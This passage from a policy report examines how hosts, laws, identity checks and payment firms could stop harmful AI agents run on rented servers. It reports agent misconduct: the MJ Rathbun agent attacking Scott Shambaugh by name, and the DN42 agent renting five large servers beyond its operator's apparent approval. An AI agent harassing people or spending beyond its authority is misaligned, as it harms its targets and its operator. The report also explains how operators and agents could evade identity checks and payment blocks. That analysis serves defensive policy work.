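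A report to a host might therefore stop a scam that goes on for weeks, but it is unlikely to prevent the first several harmful acts. A host could respond faster by limiting a server's outgoing connections while it investigates, as the Dutch host did during denial-of-service attacks. If the complaint turned out to be wrong, this would have done less harm than a suspension. But limiting connections would do little against an agent that sends one damaging message an hour, because that takes hardly any capacity.

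### Hosts that ignore complaints

The experiments measure what happened to the websites but not what hosts did with the reports. Bijmans and colleagues could also see how the host they studied handled reports, because Dutch financial investigators had raided it in 2020 and copied its records. The company had received about 1.3 million abuse reports since 2011. It notified a customer about only 2.6% of them, after a median delay of 48 hours.

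About three-quarters of the complaints were about copyright, and the company almost always ignored those. Without them, the share rises to 9.7%. The table compares the industry's priorities with the company's behaviour.

| Type of abuse | Industry priority | Reports | Share that led to a notice | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material, other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | Under an hour |
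| Botnet control, denial of service | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing, password-guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Scanning, comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies by country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |

Spam received more attention than phishing, although the industry ranks spam lower. Bijmans and colleagues attribute this to Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam. Many email services refuse messages from these addresses, and if a host doesn't respond, Spamhaus can list its whole network. Spamhaus did this to the company in 2011, and thousands of the company's users could no longer send email. The company later notified customers about 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84% of its botnet reports.

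Individuals had much less success. At least 57,562 reports came from Fail2Ban, a program that can send complaints automatically when someone repeatedly fails to log in to a server, and these rarely led to a notice. Even reports of child abuse material from individuals got almost no response. The company started taking that material much more seriously in 2019 and 2020, when the Dutch government was putting pressure on hosts. It set up an online form for such complaints, and 94% of the reports made through it led to a quick notice.

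This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the sender doesn't matter, because StopBadware had a good reputation but no means of punishing a host, whereas Spamhaus could cut off the host's email. The Dutch company was also much less cooperative than an average host. Its records aren't from a controlled experiment, and Spamhaus may have sent better evidence. Still, the company openly told customers that it acted only when forced to. A victim of an agent at such a host would do better to persuade an organisation like Spamhaus to take up the complaint than to write to the host.

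#### Bulletproof hosting

In the industry, a bulletproof host is a company that deliberately ignores complaints and attracts criminals as customers. Police, researchers and journalists had all used the term for the Dutch company. Bijmans and colleagues think it's too strong, because the company acted on some reports and they found no sign that it had set out to enable abuse. The company did as little as it could without endangering its business. In 2014 it shut down the servers of a reseller it accused of offering bulletproof hosting, then took the reseller back after some discussion. Over nine years it dropped only four customers for abuse, all over denial-of-service attacks.

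Bulletproof sellers often have no data centre of their own. Bijmans and colleagues cite earlier research that found 80% of the addresses on Spamhaus's lists in 2016 belonged to blocks a larger company had passed on to someone else. Customers of legitimate providers held half of those.

MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch police seized in 2018, worked in a similar way. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analysed its databases and found that it had become a marketplace where merchants offered servers from hundreds of legitimate hosts. A complaint that fails with the seller may therefore succeed with the company that owns the server. The study concentrates on MaxiDed's suppliers, customers and finances, and doesn't show how MaxiDed handled complaints.

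Governments have begun to impose sanctions on these companies. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Zservers in February, Aeza Group in July and Media Land in November, accusing the three Russian hosts of serving ransomware gangs and other criminals. The sanctions make it illegal for Americans to do business with them. Also in November, the US cyber security agency CISA and its partners published guidance called *Bulletproof Defense*, which advises internet providers to list the addresses that bulletproof hosts use and filter traffic from those addresses, while taking care not to block legitimate users of the same networks.

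Most people who run a harmful agent probably don't need a bulletproof host. These hosts suit criminals who expect constant complaints about the same server, and they tend to cost more. An agent that works through a service such as GitHub, as MJ Rathbun did, may never prompt a complaint to its host.

### What the law requires of hosts

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to all hosting services since February 2024, including companies that only rent out servers. Article 16 requires them to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The person reporting it must explain where the content is and why it is illegal. The host must then decide on the report in a timely and objective way and tell that person the result. If the report makes it obvious that the content is illegal and the host does nothing, the host can lose its protection from liability.

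This procedure works well for a fake bank website on an agent's server. It works less well for conduct, because the act defines illegal content as a kind of information, and the complaint in the earlier forum example is about what the server is doing to the forum. The host might reply that it stores nothing illegal.

The act also requires online platforms, such as social networks, to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities have recognised as good at spotting illegal content. Bijmans and colleagues think this should help, but ask why each country has to appoint its own flaggers to fight spam and malware, which are much the same everywhere. The requirement covers only services that make customers' content available to the public, so a company that just rents out virtual servers doesn't have to give these reports priority.

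Under Article 18, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police. A message in which an agent threatens to kill someone would qualify, but ordinary fraud would not. The host doesn't have to look for such information, because Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor customers. If an agent's traffic is encrypted, the host would in most cases first learn of the threat from the victim.

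The United States has no general equivalent. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most lawsuits over what their customers publish, whether or not anyone has complained. A host must still remove material after a valid copyright complaint to keep its protection from copyright claims, and must report child sexual abuse material that it learns about. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime, but Bijmans and colleagues point out that it gives no procedure for dealing with abuse. For most of the harm an agent might do, an American host decides under its own terms of service whether to respond.

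### Should hosts judge what their customers do?

Many people in the hosting business think hosts shouldn't police their customers. The Dutch company told customers that it passed on complaints only because the authorities demanded it and that "we don't want to play judge ourselves". That position is convenient for a company that earns money from abusive customers, but more respectable firms have made the same argument. In August 2022 Cloudflare compared itself to a telephone company, which doesn't cut off a customer's line for saying offensive things.

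A host can't see the context of a dispute, and often its only effective response is to shut down a whole server, which may also run an online shop or a medical practice's booking system. If the law punishes hosts for leaving harmful material online but not for removing lawful material, they will tend to remove too much. Opponents of a proposed American law on child abuse material raised this concern, and some critics of the Digital Services Act have said that it undermines freedom of speech. People also make false complaints to silence others, and an AI agent can write a convincing one in seconds.

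Those who want hosts to do more reply that hosts already make such judgements. Hosts cut off spammers to protect their email service and attackers to protect their network, so refusing to protect anyone else is also a choice. A few days after making the telephone comparison, Cloudflare itself blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, because it saw an immediate threat to human life. The Digital Services Act addresses some of the risk of overreaction by requiring hosts to give customers reasons for removing content or suspending an account.

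The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the host can check the complaint against its own records. A host can measure whether a server is scanning a network or flooding it with traffic, without taking anyone's side. But whether an agent's blog post is defamatory is a question for a court, and a host that tried to settle it would be relying on the complainant's word. The objection is therefore convincing for an attack like the one on Shambaugh, but it gives a host little excuse for ignoring well-documented attacks on other people's machines.

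## Identity checks on people who rent servers

If a host knows its customers only by email address and card number, an operator whose server it has shut down may be able to open a new account the same day, and a victim may not know whom to sue. Some governments have therefore tried to make hosts check their customers' identities, as banks do. India has had such a rule since 2022, while the United States drafted one in 2024 and appears never to have finished it.

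### What a know-your-customer scheme does

Under a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, an American bank collects each customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number. It verifies these details, usually against a passport or an outside database, and keeps the records for years after the customer leaves. It also watches the account for warning signs, such as payments that don't fit the customer's business, and reports suspicious activity to the authorities.

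American regulators have proposed extending this model to companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency. The Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, published the draft, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, in June 2026. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), each issuer would need a written programme for identifying and verifying account holders and would have to keep certain records for five years. KPMG's *GENIUS Act* describes the aim as requirements comparable to those for banks and brokers.

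A KYC scheme for hosts could deter people from misusing servers, because they would know the host had their name. It could also help the police or a court identify the operator of an agent that had done harm.

Identity checks deter only people who expect to cause trouble. The operators in the three main cases described earlier apparently didn't, so a passport check probably wouldn't have deterred them, though it might have made them more careful. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running after its attack on Scott Shambaugh, which is an easier decision for someone who expects to stay anonymous.

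Identifying an operator afterwards takes several steps, and a host's identity check helps with only one of them. Shambaugh would first have needed GitHub to disclose the IP address the agent connected from, probably under a court order. If the address belonged to a host, he would then have needed the host to identify its customer. A KYC check makes the host's customer details more reliable but doesn't speed up either disclosure. In the DN42 case, Amazon already had the operator's details, and there is no report of anyone asking for them.

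### The American proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order on malicious cyber activity that directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for how companies that rent out servers check their customers' identities. Commerce asked for ideas that September and received 21 comments. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published the full draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), three years after the order.

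The government argued that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to new ones before officials can get the records through legal process. It said some rent from foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are. Hosts had no common practice for checking identity at the time, and commenters told Commerce that hosts normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

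The draft covered American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing resources on which customers run their own software. It named virtual private servers and included free trials, so it would have applied to a $5 server running OpenClaw. American resellers would also have had to comply, but the foreign subsidiaries of American hosts would not.

Hosts would have had to collect these details from every new customer:

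- name and address
- email address and telephone number
- how the customer pays and where the money comes from
- the IP addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

Login IP addresses could be especially useful for tracing an agent, because an operator who gives a false name may still log in to the host's control panel from home.

Hosts would have had to verify only foreign customers. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to verify its foreign beneficial owners, meaning foreigners who substantially controlled the company or held at least 25% of it. Each host could have chosen its own method, with or without documents, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the person was. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Hosts would have had to keep the records for two years after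 the customer last used the account or closed it.

An American host could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar scheme. A host that received evidence that a reseller wasn't doing so had 30 days to end the relationship.

Compared with the rules for banks, the draft was weakest on monitoring customers and reporting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether hosts should report warning signs to the government, but the draft included no general reporting duty like a bank's duty to report suspicious payments. This matters for agents because an operator can honestly pass an identity check on the first day and lose control of the agent months later.

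#### Special measures and training reports

The draft would also have given Commerce two "special measures". Commerce could have banned or restricted accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of abuse, or for people in a country where many customers or resellers were involved in abuse. It would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business.

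Under a separate duty from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, hosts would have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. This duty would not have covered operators of private agents, because they use models that somebody else has already trained.

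#### Where the rule stands

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). As of December 2026, Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an unofficial database, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026, with no final rule attached. That entry is weak evidence by itself, but a final rule would have been hard to miss because it would have forced every large American cloud company to change how it signs up customers.

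Part of the proposal has also lost its legal basis. The training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers both came from Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The identity checks on hosts' foreign customers came from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not cover. Commerce could still finish that part, but the draft currently puts no obligations on American hosts.

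### What a check would cost

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include hosts, cloud companies and sellers of domain names, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. One of its main objections was cost. Commerce had estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

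The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants a small server. In the same survey, nearly all the banks had KYC teams of 500 to 3,000 people, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is at most about eight reviews per employee per month, which suggests they mainly reviewed complicated business clients. Comparing one person's passport with a selfie, as the firm Persona does for Anthropic, is a much smaller job.

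Even Commerce's own figure of $39 is high for the cheapest servers, since it equals nearly eight months' rent at $5 a month. A host could recover that amount from a customer who stayed for years, but would lose money on someone who rented a server for a weekend project.

Commerce also assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 affected accounts a year. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 checks take about 330 hours. A host with 100,000 new foreign customers a year would need about 33,000 hours and spend $3.9 million, unless it automated most of the work.

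Automation has a large fixed cost. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a scheme. For a host with 10,000 customers, $1 million would be $100 each, or 20 months' rent on a $5-a-month server. The member opposed the rule, so its estimate may be high, but a small host would still have far fewer customers to spread the cost over than a big cloud company with millions of accounts.

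The coalition also argued that hosts would have to verify every customer. A host can't know that a customer is American without checking, and an error could lead to a civil penalty of up to $250,000. This argument is convincing, because a foreign hacker could otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American. But verifying everyone would include Americans who rent servers from American companies, and the coalition doubted that the emergency powers behind the rule extend to those rentals, since the powers cover transactions with a foreign interest.

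Some other objections concern the drafting. The proposal's definition of covered services depended partly on whether customers could run software that is "not predefined", and the coalition feared this could include blogging sites and online storage. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, while the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000. Limiting the rule to companies that rent out servers would remove much of this uncertainty, but it would still cover thousands of small sellers if the coalition's count is even roughly right.

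Hosts could apply for an exemption if they had a good programme for deterring abuse. The coalition objected that the draft set no timetable for decisions and gave Commerce complete discretion to refuse. Its members preferred to develop their own best practices, such as comparing an account's activity with its past behaviour. These comparisons can help detect spam or network attacks, but they would rarely single out a harmful agent.

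### How operators could avoid the checks

The strongest evidence in the coalition's filing came from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president. In September 2023 the committee concluded that checking foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors. But it said nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the trade-offs between ways of telling foreign abusers from domestic ones. Its conclusion is therefore an informed prediction, and Commerce also had no measurements to support the opposite view.

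Resellers are a weak point because, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition explains, they guard their customer lists as valuable commercial property. The Commerce Department's answer was to have resellers check identities and keep the records themselves. This works when the reseller is honest, but it would have been little help with a bulletproof marketplace such as MaxiDed.

Operators can also use someone else's identity by buying stolen documents, paying a stand-in or tricking a victim into completing a real check, as the Russian-speaking actor in Anthropic's September 2026 report did. The advisory committee expected the market in stolen identities to grow if hosts began asking for identification. A check passed under a false identity is in one respect worse than no check, because it gives investigators an innocent person's name. A hacker can also avoid signing up by taking over a legitimate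 customer's server.

The easiest way to avoid one country's rule is to rent a server in another, and an operator can move an agent there by copying its files. The American proposal would have covered DigitalOcean, an American company, but generally not Chinese companies selling servers outside the United States. Hunt.io found slightly more exposed OpenClaw servers at the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent than at DigitalOcean.

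An operator could instead run the agent at home. The coalition makes a related argument about hackers, who can buy a used computer and connect it to any open Wi-Fi network. It adds that rented servers are less dangerous because the host keeps control of the machine. This advantage applies to agents too, because if identity checks pushed operators onto home computers or uncooperative foreign hosts, victims would lose access to a company that could switch the agent off.

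These methods take some effort, which most people who run a careless agent have no reason to make. Few hobbyists would buy a stolen passport to rent a $5 server. A KYC scheme would probably get true names from operators who mean no harm, but fail more often with fraudsters. It would therefore be more useful for finding the owner of an agent that has gone wrong than against the foreign hackers whom the American proposal targeted.

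Many careless operators pay with their own bank card, and their bank knows who they are. In those cases, an identity check at the host would save investigators a step. It would help most when the payment doesn't identify a person, as can happen when a host accepts cryptocurrency. A check that requires a live face scan might also prevent an agent from renting more servers without its operator's help.

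### People with good reasons to be anonymous

Identity checks also affect people who have nothing to do with crime. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was particularly concerned about people living under repressive governments, who may use foreign servers to read banned websites or send files safely. Most of them are not Americans, so hosts would have had to verify their identities and might have had to turn away anyone they couldn't verify.

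Identity records also create risks for customers. A dissident who rents a server to publish news has to trust the host to protect the records from thieves and to resist government demands for them. Someone hiding from a violent former partner might prefer not to give a small hosting company their home address. The American draft required hosts to store the records securely and limit access to people who needed it. Those rules reduce the risk of theft, but they don't protect customers from a government with the legal power to demand the records.

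The people whom anonymous agents harm have interests too. MJ Rathbun could attack Shambaugh by name while its operator remained anonymous.

Hosts could reduce the conflict by having a separate company check the documents and confirm only that the customer had passed. A court could then order that company to reveal the name in a serious case. Commerce asked for suggestions about such privacy-protecting methods but did not require one. This approach would protect customers from a careless host, but the checking company would still hold their names, and a dissident may consider that too dangerous.

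Hosts could also wait for a well-documented complaint before asking for identification. Most customers would stay anonymous, and the host would perform far fewer checks. But an operator who received such a request could abandon the account and start again with another host, so the request would work better as a condition for restoring a suspended server than as a way to identify who had been using it.

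### India's directions of 2022

India went ahead with a broader rule. On 28 April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber security incidents, issued directions for sellers of virtual private servers, cloud companies, data centres and virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN passes a customer's internet traffic through another computer, which hides the customer's IP address from the websites they visit.

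| | American proposal, 2024 | Indian directions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | American hosts and resellers; foreign resellers of American services | Data centres, cloud companies, sellers of virtual private servers and VPNs |
| Whose identity they verify | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | All customers |
| Contact details | Name, address, email, telephone | The same, with name, address and telephone number validated |
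| IP addresses | Those from which the customer uses or manages the account | The one used at sign-up, and those the company assigns to the customer |
| Other details | Means and source of payment | Dates and purpose of the rental; ownership of the customer |
| How long they keep records | Two years after last use or closure | At least five years after the customer leaves |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently still a proposal | In force |

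India's records are better suited to tracing an agent than the American ones. An Indian host must keep a record for years of who rented each IP address, which is what a victim needs to know after finding an agent's IP address in a website's logs. The American list mostly covers where the customer logged in from, although a host would often have its own record of which customer had which server.

The directions also require companies to record why the customer is renting the service. An operator could truthfully write "personal assistant" and still end up with an agent that harasses someone, so the record is unlikely to reveal much.

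VPN companies objected most publicly, because many of them promise not to record their customers' activity. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India in 2022. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian IP addresses through machines in Singapore and Britain. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said companies that didn't want to follow the rules were free to leave. CERT-In later explained that the VPN requirements did not apply to VPNs that companies run for their own staff, and postponed the customer checks until late September. A small Indian host, SnTHostings, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court.

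No published study appears to have tested whether the directions reduced abuse from Indian servers or helped the police identify more offenders. A useful study would compare abuse from Indian IP addresses before and after September 2022 with the trend in similar countries. It would also have to check whether the abusive customers had moved elsewhere.

The VPN companies' departure shows that a service can leave a country and keep selling to people there. This is some evidence that people who run agents could also avoid India's rules by renting servers abroad, since a server in Singapore works as well for most agents as one in Mumbai. But the VPN companies left because their product depends on privacy, and an ordinary host has less reason to give up its Indian data centres.

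### Why rules on large AI computing miss small servers

Much of the work on identity checks in AI policy concerns customers much larger than the individuals who run agents. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. Few customers need that much, so the scheme could leave ordinary users alone. This makes sense for overseeing AI development, but it leaves out almost everyone who runs an agent.

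The same is true of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the American chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including who owns them.

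Until then, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the government had not treated renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

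The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The total can include several data centres if they work together as one system. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units. It takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold.

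The table compares this with the ways of running an agent described earlier. Its figures are based on H100 processors that each rent for $2 to $4 an hour.

| Set-up | AI processors rented | Monthly cost | Share of the chip rule's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using a commercial model | None | $5–$10, plus the model's charges | 0% |
| Agent with a small open-weight model | 1 | $1,400–$2,900 | 0.13% |
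| Agent with one of the largest open-weight models | 8 | $11,500–$23,000 | 1.1% |
| Customer at the threshold | About 760 | $1.1–$2.2 million | 100% |

A customer at the threshold spends at least 100,000 times as much on computing as someone with a $5 or $10 server. Even an operator who avoids model providers by renting eight processors uses about a hundredth of the amount that triggers the rule. The rule wouldn't cover most operators anyway, because it applies to companies from particular countries.

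The model provider's computers do the heavy calculation for an ordinary agent, and even that amount is small. On its default timer, OpenClaw can send a model about 4.8 million tokens a day, in 48 runs of 100,000 tokens each. If the model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to process each token, the agent needs about 10^18 operations a day, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. One H100 chip running at full speed could do this in about 16 minutes.

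The training reports in the 2024 proposal were even less relevant to agents that individuals run on rented servers. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for a single training run. A cheap server performing 200 billion operations per second would take about 16 million years to reach it.

Lowering these thresholds wouldn't help much, because an agent's computing power has little to do with the harm it can do. An agent that harasses a stranger may run on the same kind of server as a recipe blog, so with a threshold low enough to include the agent, hosts would again have to check nearly everyone.

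## Cutting off payments to harmful agents

Running an agent costs its operator money, mainly for server rent and model charges, so a payment firm could in principle stop an agent that a host or model provider leaves alone. The agent may also have its own money, which it earns from sales, donations or fraud, or spends on purchases.

The bank that issued the operator's card can refuse charges for the agent's running costs. The host and model provider could also refuse the operator's payments, but they rarely need to because they can close the operator's account. If the agent has its own money, a card issuer or wallet company can block its purchases. If the agent sells something, the bank that collects its card payments can cut off that income.

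### Following spam to the bank

The strongest evidence that cutting off payments can reduce online abuse comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam from the message to the bank that collected the money. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, partly by running copies of spam-sending programs in a controlled environment. Their software visited the sites and grouped similar pages. The shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software belonged to 45 sales programmes, which handled the orders and paid spammers a commission.

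The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. Banks authorised 76 of these and completed 56, and all but seven of the paid-for products arrived. The company that issued the cards showed the researchers which bank had collected each payment for the seller.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. When the researchers weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks served more than 95% of the trade, and one bank in Azerbaijan served over 60%. The researchers didn't buy from every site, so they calculated these shares by assuming that all the shops in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

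Web hosting was much less concentrated. A spammer could replace a lost server on demand, for as little as $30 a month at a host that ignored complaints, but replacing a bank took days or weeks. Few banks knowingly accepted sellers who advertised through spam, and those that did often held back part of the revenue in case customers demanded refunds. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study and found only one new bank.

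### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Card companies soon tested the idea in practice. Krebs on Security (2012) explained that Visa's and MasterCard's contracts prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. If a shop was counterfeiting a company's brand, the company could make a test purchase and complain to the card network. The network would then warn the shop's bank, which faced escalating fines unless it contested the complaint or prevented further sales.

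For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes for two years and completed 429 of 676 attempted orders. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account (the seller's account for collecting card payments) disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table compares what happened after such accounts fell out of use, with and without a complaint.

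| What the programme did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further sale to the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly led programmes to switch banks. Switching could be expensive, because the old bank might keep more than $1 million in revenue it had withheld. But the share of programmes that stopped selling to the researchers was only slightly higher after a complaint.

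Results differed greatly between products. Among pirated-software accounts, 6 of the 16 with complaints led to no further sale, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Pharmacy accounts showed no such difference (4 of 32 with complaints, compared with 26 of 141 without). These groups are small, and the complaints were not randomly assigned. McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software sellers to persistence, since one manufacturer had complained about every programme and every new account the programmes opened. Within weeks, one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. In slides on Microsoft's website (2013), Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, identifies the manufacturer as Microsoft.

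Two software programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds to complain. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents or a prescription to screen out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders went through. Other sellers disguised their business, and by 2012 close to 70% of the pharmacy transactions carried the wrong category code. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

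Some sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that by all accounts these attempts failed, because most Western customers expected to pay by card. The method therefore depended on sellers who needed card payments from ordinary people, and on someone with the right to complain who was willing to keep complaining.

### Why harmful agents are harder to starve

An agent that runs a fake online shop meets these conditions. A victim's bank statement would identify the merchant account, and the seller's bank could close it without knowing that an AI was involved. But the agents in the three main cases sold nothing. The DN42 agent's operator asked for money in Ethereum, so there was no merchant account to close.

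Blocking payments for an agent's running costs isn't much easier. A card issuer sees a small monthly payment to a host and a varying one to a model provider, as it would for any hobbyist. It has no reason to suspect either payment until somebody links the harmful agent to the cardholder. Anyone who has made that link has usually found the operator's account at the host or model provider, and can ask that company to close it. Blocking the card would be slower, and the operator could use another one.

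The spam method might work better against hosts that ignore complaints. A host that accepts cards also needs a merchant account, and losing it would affect its whole business. But renting out a server is legal, so a complaint against the host would have to show that it knowingly served criminals. The method also wouldn't affect hosts that take only cryptocurrency, because they have no merchant account. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on hosts that serve harmful agents.

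### How agents pay in 2026

An operator can give an agent an ordinary card number, but the agent can then spend up to the card's full limit. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in 2025, instead replace the card number with a substitute that works only for a particular agent and within limits the cardholder sets. The bank still knows who the cardholder is and can cancel the substitute.

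Cards and business accounts work poorly for very small purchases. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent that needs one piece of data can't wait for somebody to open an account with the seller and approve an invoice. A system called x402 is meant to solve this problem. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved for payments but hardly any websites used.

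Suppose an agent requests a price feed from a website that charges for it. The website replies with code 402 and payment instructions. The agent signs an authorisation with its cryptocurrency wallet's secret key and sends it back. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The website then sends the data. The agent normally pays in USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar issued by the American company Circle.

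The facilitator and the website see a wallet address, which doesn't reveal a name. An x402 payment looks the same on the public ledger as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of authorisation (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026), and nothing on the ledger marks who controls a payment (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, 2026). An investigator can therefore follow the money from wallet to wallet without learning whether a person or an agent sent it.

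Facilitators could still block payments, and one of them, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, dominates. It handled 77 million x402 transactions between 1 October and 26 December 2025, worth about $27 million in total and 35 cents each on average, according to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026). Only about 7% of the 53,576 servers selling through x402 used more than one facilitator. Ling and colleagues warn against treating such counts as a measure of real use, because the facilitator pays the transaction fees and anyone can generate payments almost for free.

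Coinbase is in a similar position to the spammers' banks, but it probably has less control. A spammer needed weeks to replace a bank, whereas an agent can create a new wallet in seconds without registering. If Coinbase refused payments from one wallet, the agent could try again from another. To block the second wallet, Coinbase would have to recognise that it was connected to the first, perhaps because the agent had moved money directly between them.

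Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens that are already in a customer's wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Circle and Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, do this when sanctions require it. The issuer needs only the wallet's address to freeze the tokens. But someone harassed by an agent would probably need a court or the police to persuade an issuer to act. An operator who expects a freeze can keep the agent's money in Bitcoin or Ether, which have no issuer.

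The wallet may offer another way to intervene, depending on who controls its secret key. AWS launched wallets for agents in 2026 with Coinbase and the payment firm Stripe. Weeks later, the software company Consensys released an early version of MetaMask Agent Wallet, which is self-custodial, according to Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets*. Only the holder of the secret key controls the money in a self-custodial wallet, so no wallet company can block a payment.

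| How the agent pays | Who can identify the payer | Who can block payments or freeze funds |
|---|---|---|
| Card, including the card networks' agent schemes | The bank that issued the card | The issuing bank; the card network |
| Wallet that a company controls | That company, if it has checked its customer | The same company |
| x402 | Possibly the exchange where the operator bought the stablecoins | The facilitator can refuse a payment; the stablecoin's issuer can freeze the tokens |
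| Stablecoin sent from a self-custodial wallet | Possibly the exchange | The issuer |
| Bitcoin or Ether sent from a self-custodial wallet | Possibly the exchange | Nobody can freeze the wallet; an exchange can refuse to convert the money |

Companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money are important for identifying operators because financial regulation applies mainly to them. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013 guidance from the US Treasury's FinCEN, which treats exchanges as money transmitters but not people who merely spend cryptocurrency. An agent that both earns and spends cryptocurrency may never deal with an exchange. FinCEN's proposed identity rules for stablecoin issuers might not cover the agent either, because they apply to an issuer's account holders, and an agent can receive tokens from someone else's wallet.

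### "Know Your Agent"

Gong proposes that financial firms extend customer checks to the software acting for the customer, and calls this "Know Your Agent". The table applies the proposal's five dimensions to the DN42 agent and the servers it rented from AWS.

| Dimension | What the firm should know | The DN42 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which person or company is legally behind it | AWS had its customer's account and card details |
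| Capability | Which model and tools it uses, and what it can do with them | The model is not publicly known |
| Authority | What it may do, how much it may spend, and how to withdraw permission | It is unclear whether the operator had set a limit |
| Provenance | Which instructions, data and tool calls led to an action | The operator's machine and the model provider's logs may have held this |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, dispute its actions or repair the damage | The operator; AWS could also have stopped the rented machines |

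Gong stresses that being able to do something is different from being authorized to do it. The DN42 agent was able to rent five large servers, but its operator hadn't necessarily agreed to the expense. Gong suggests letting small, pre-approved purchases go through automatically and requiring human approval for unusual amounts or new suppliers. Such a rule could well have stopped the DN42 agent's order.

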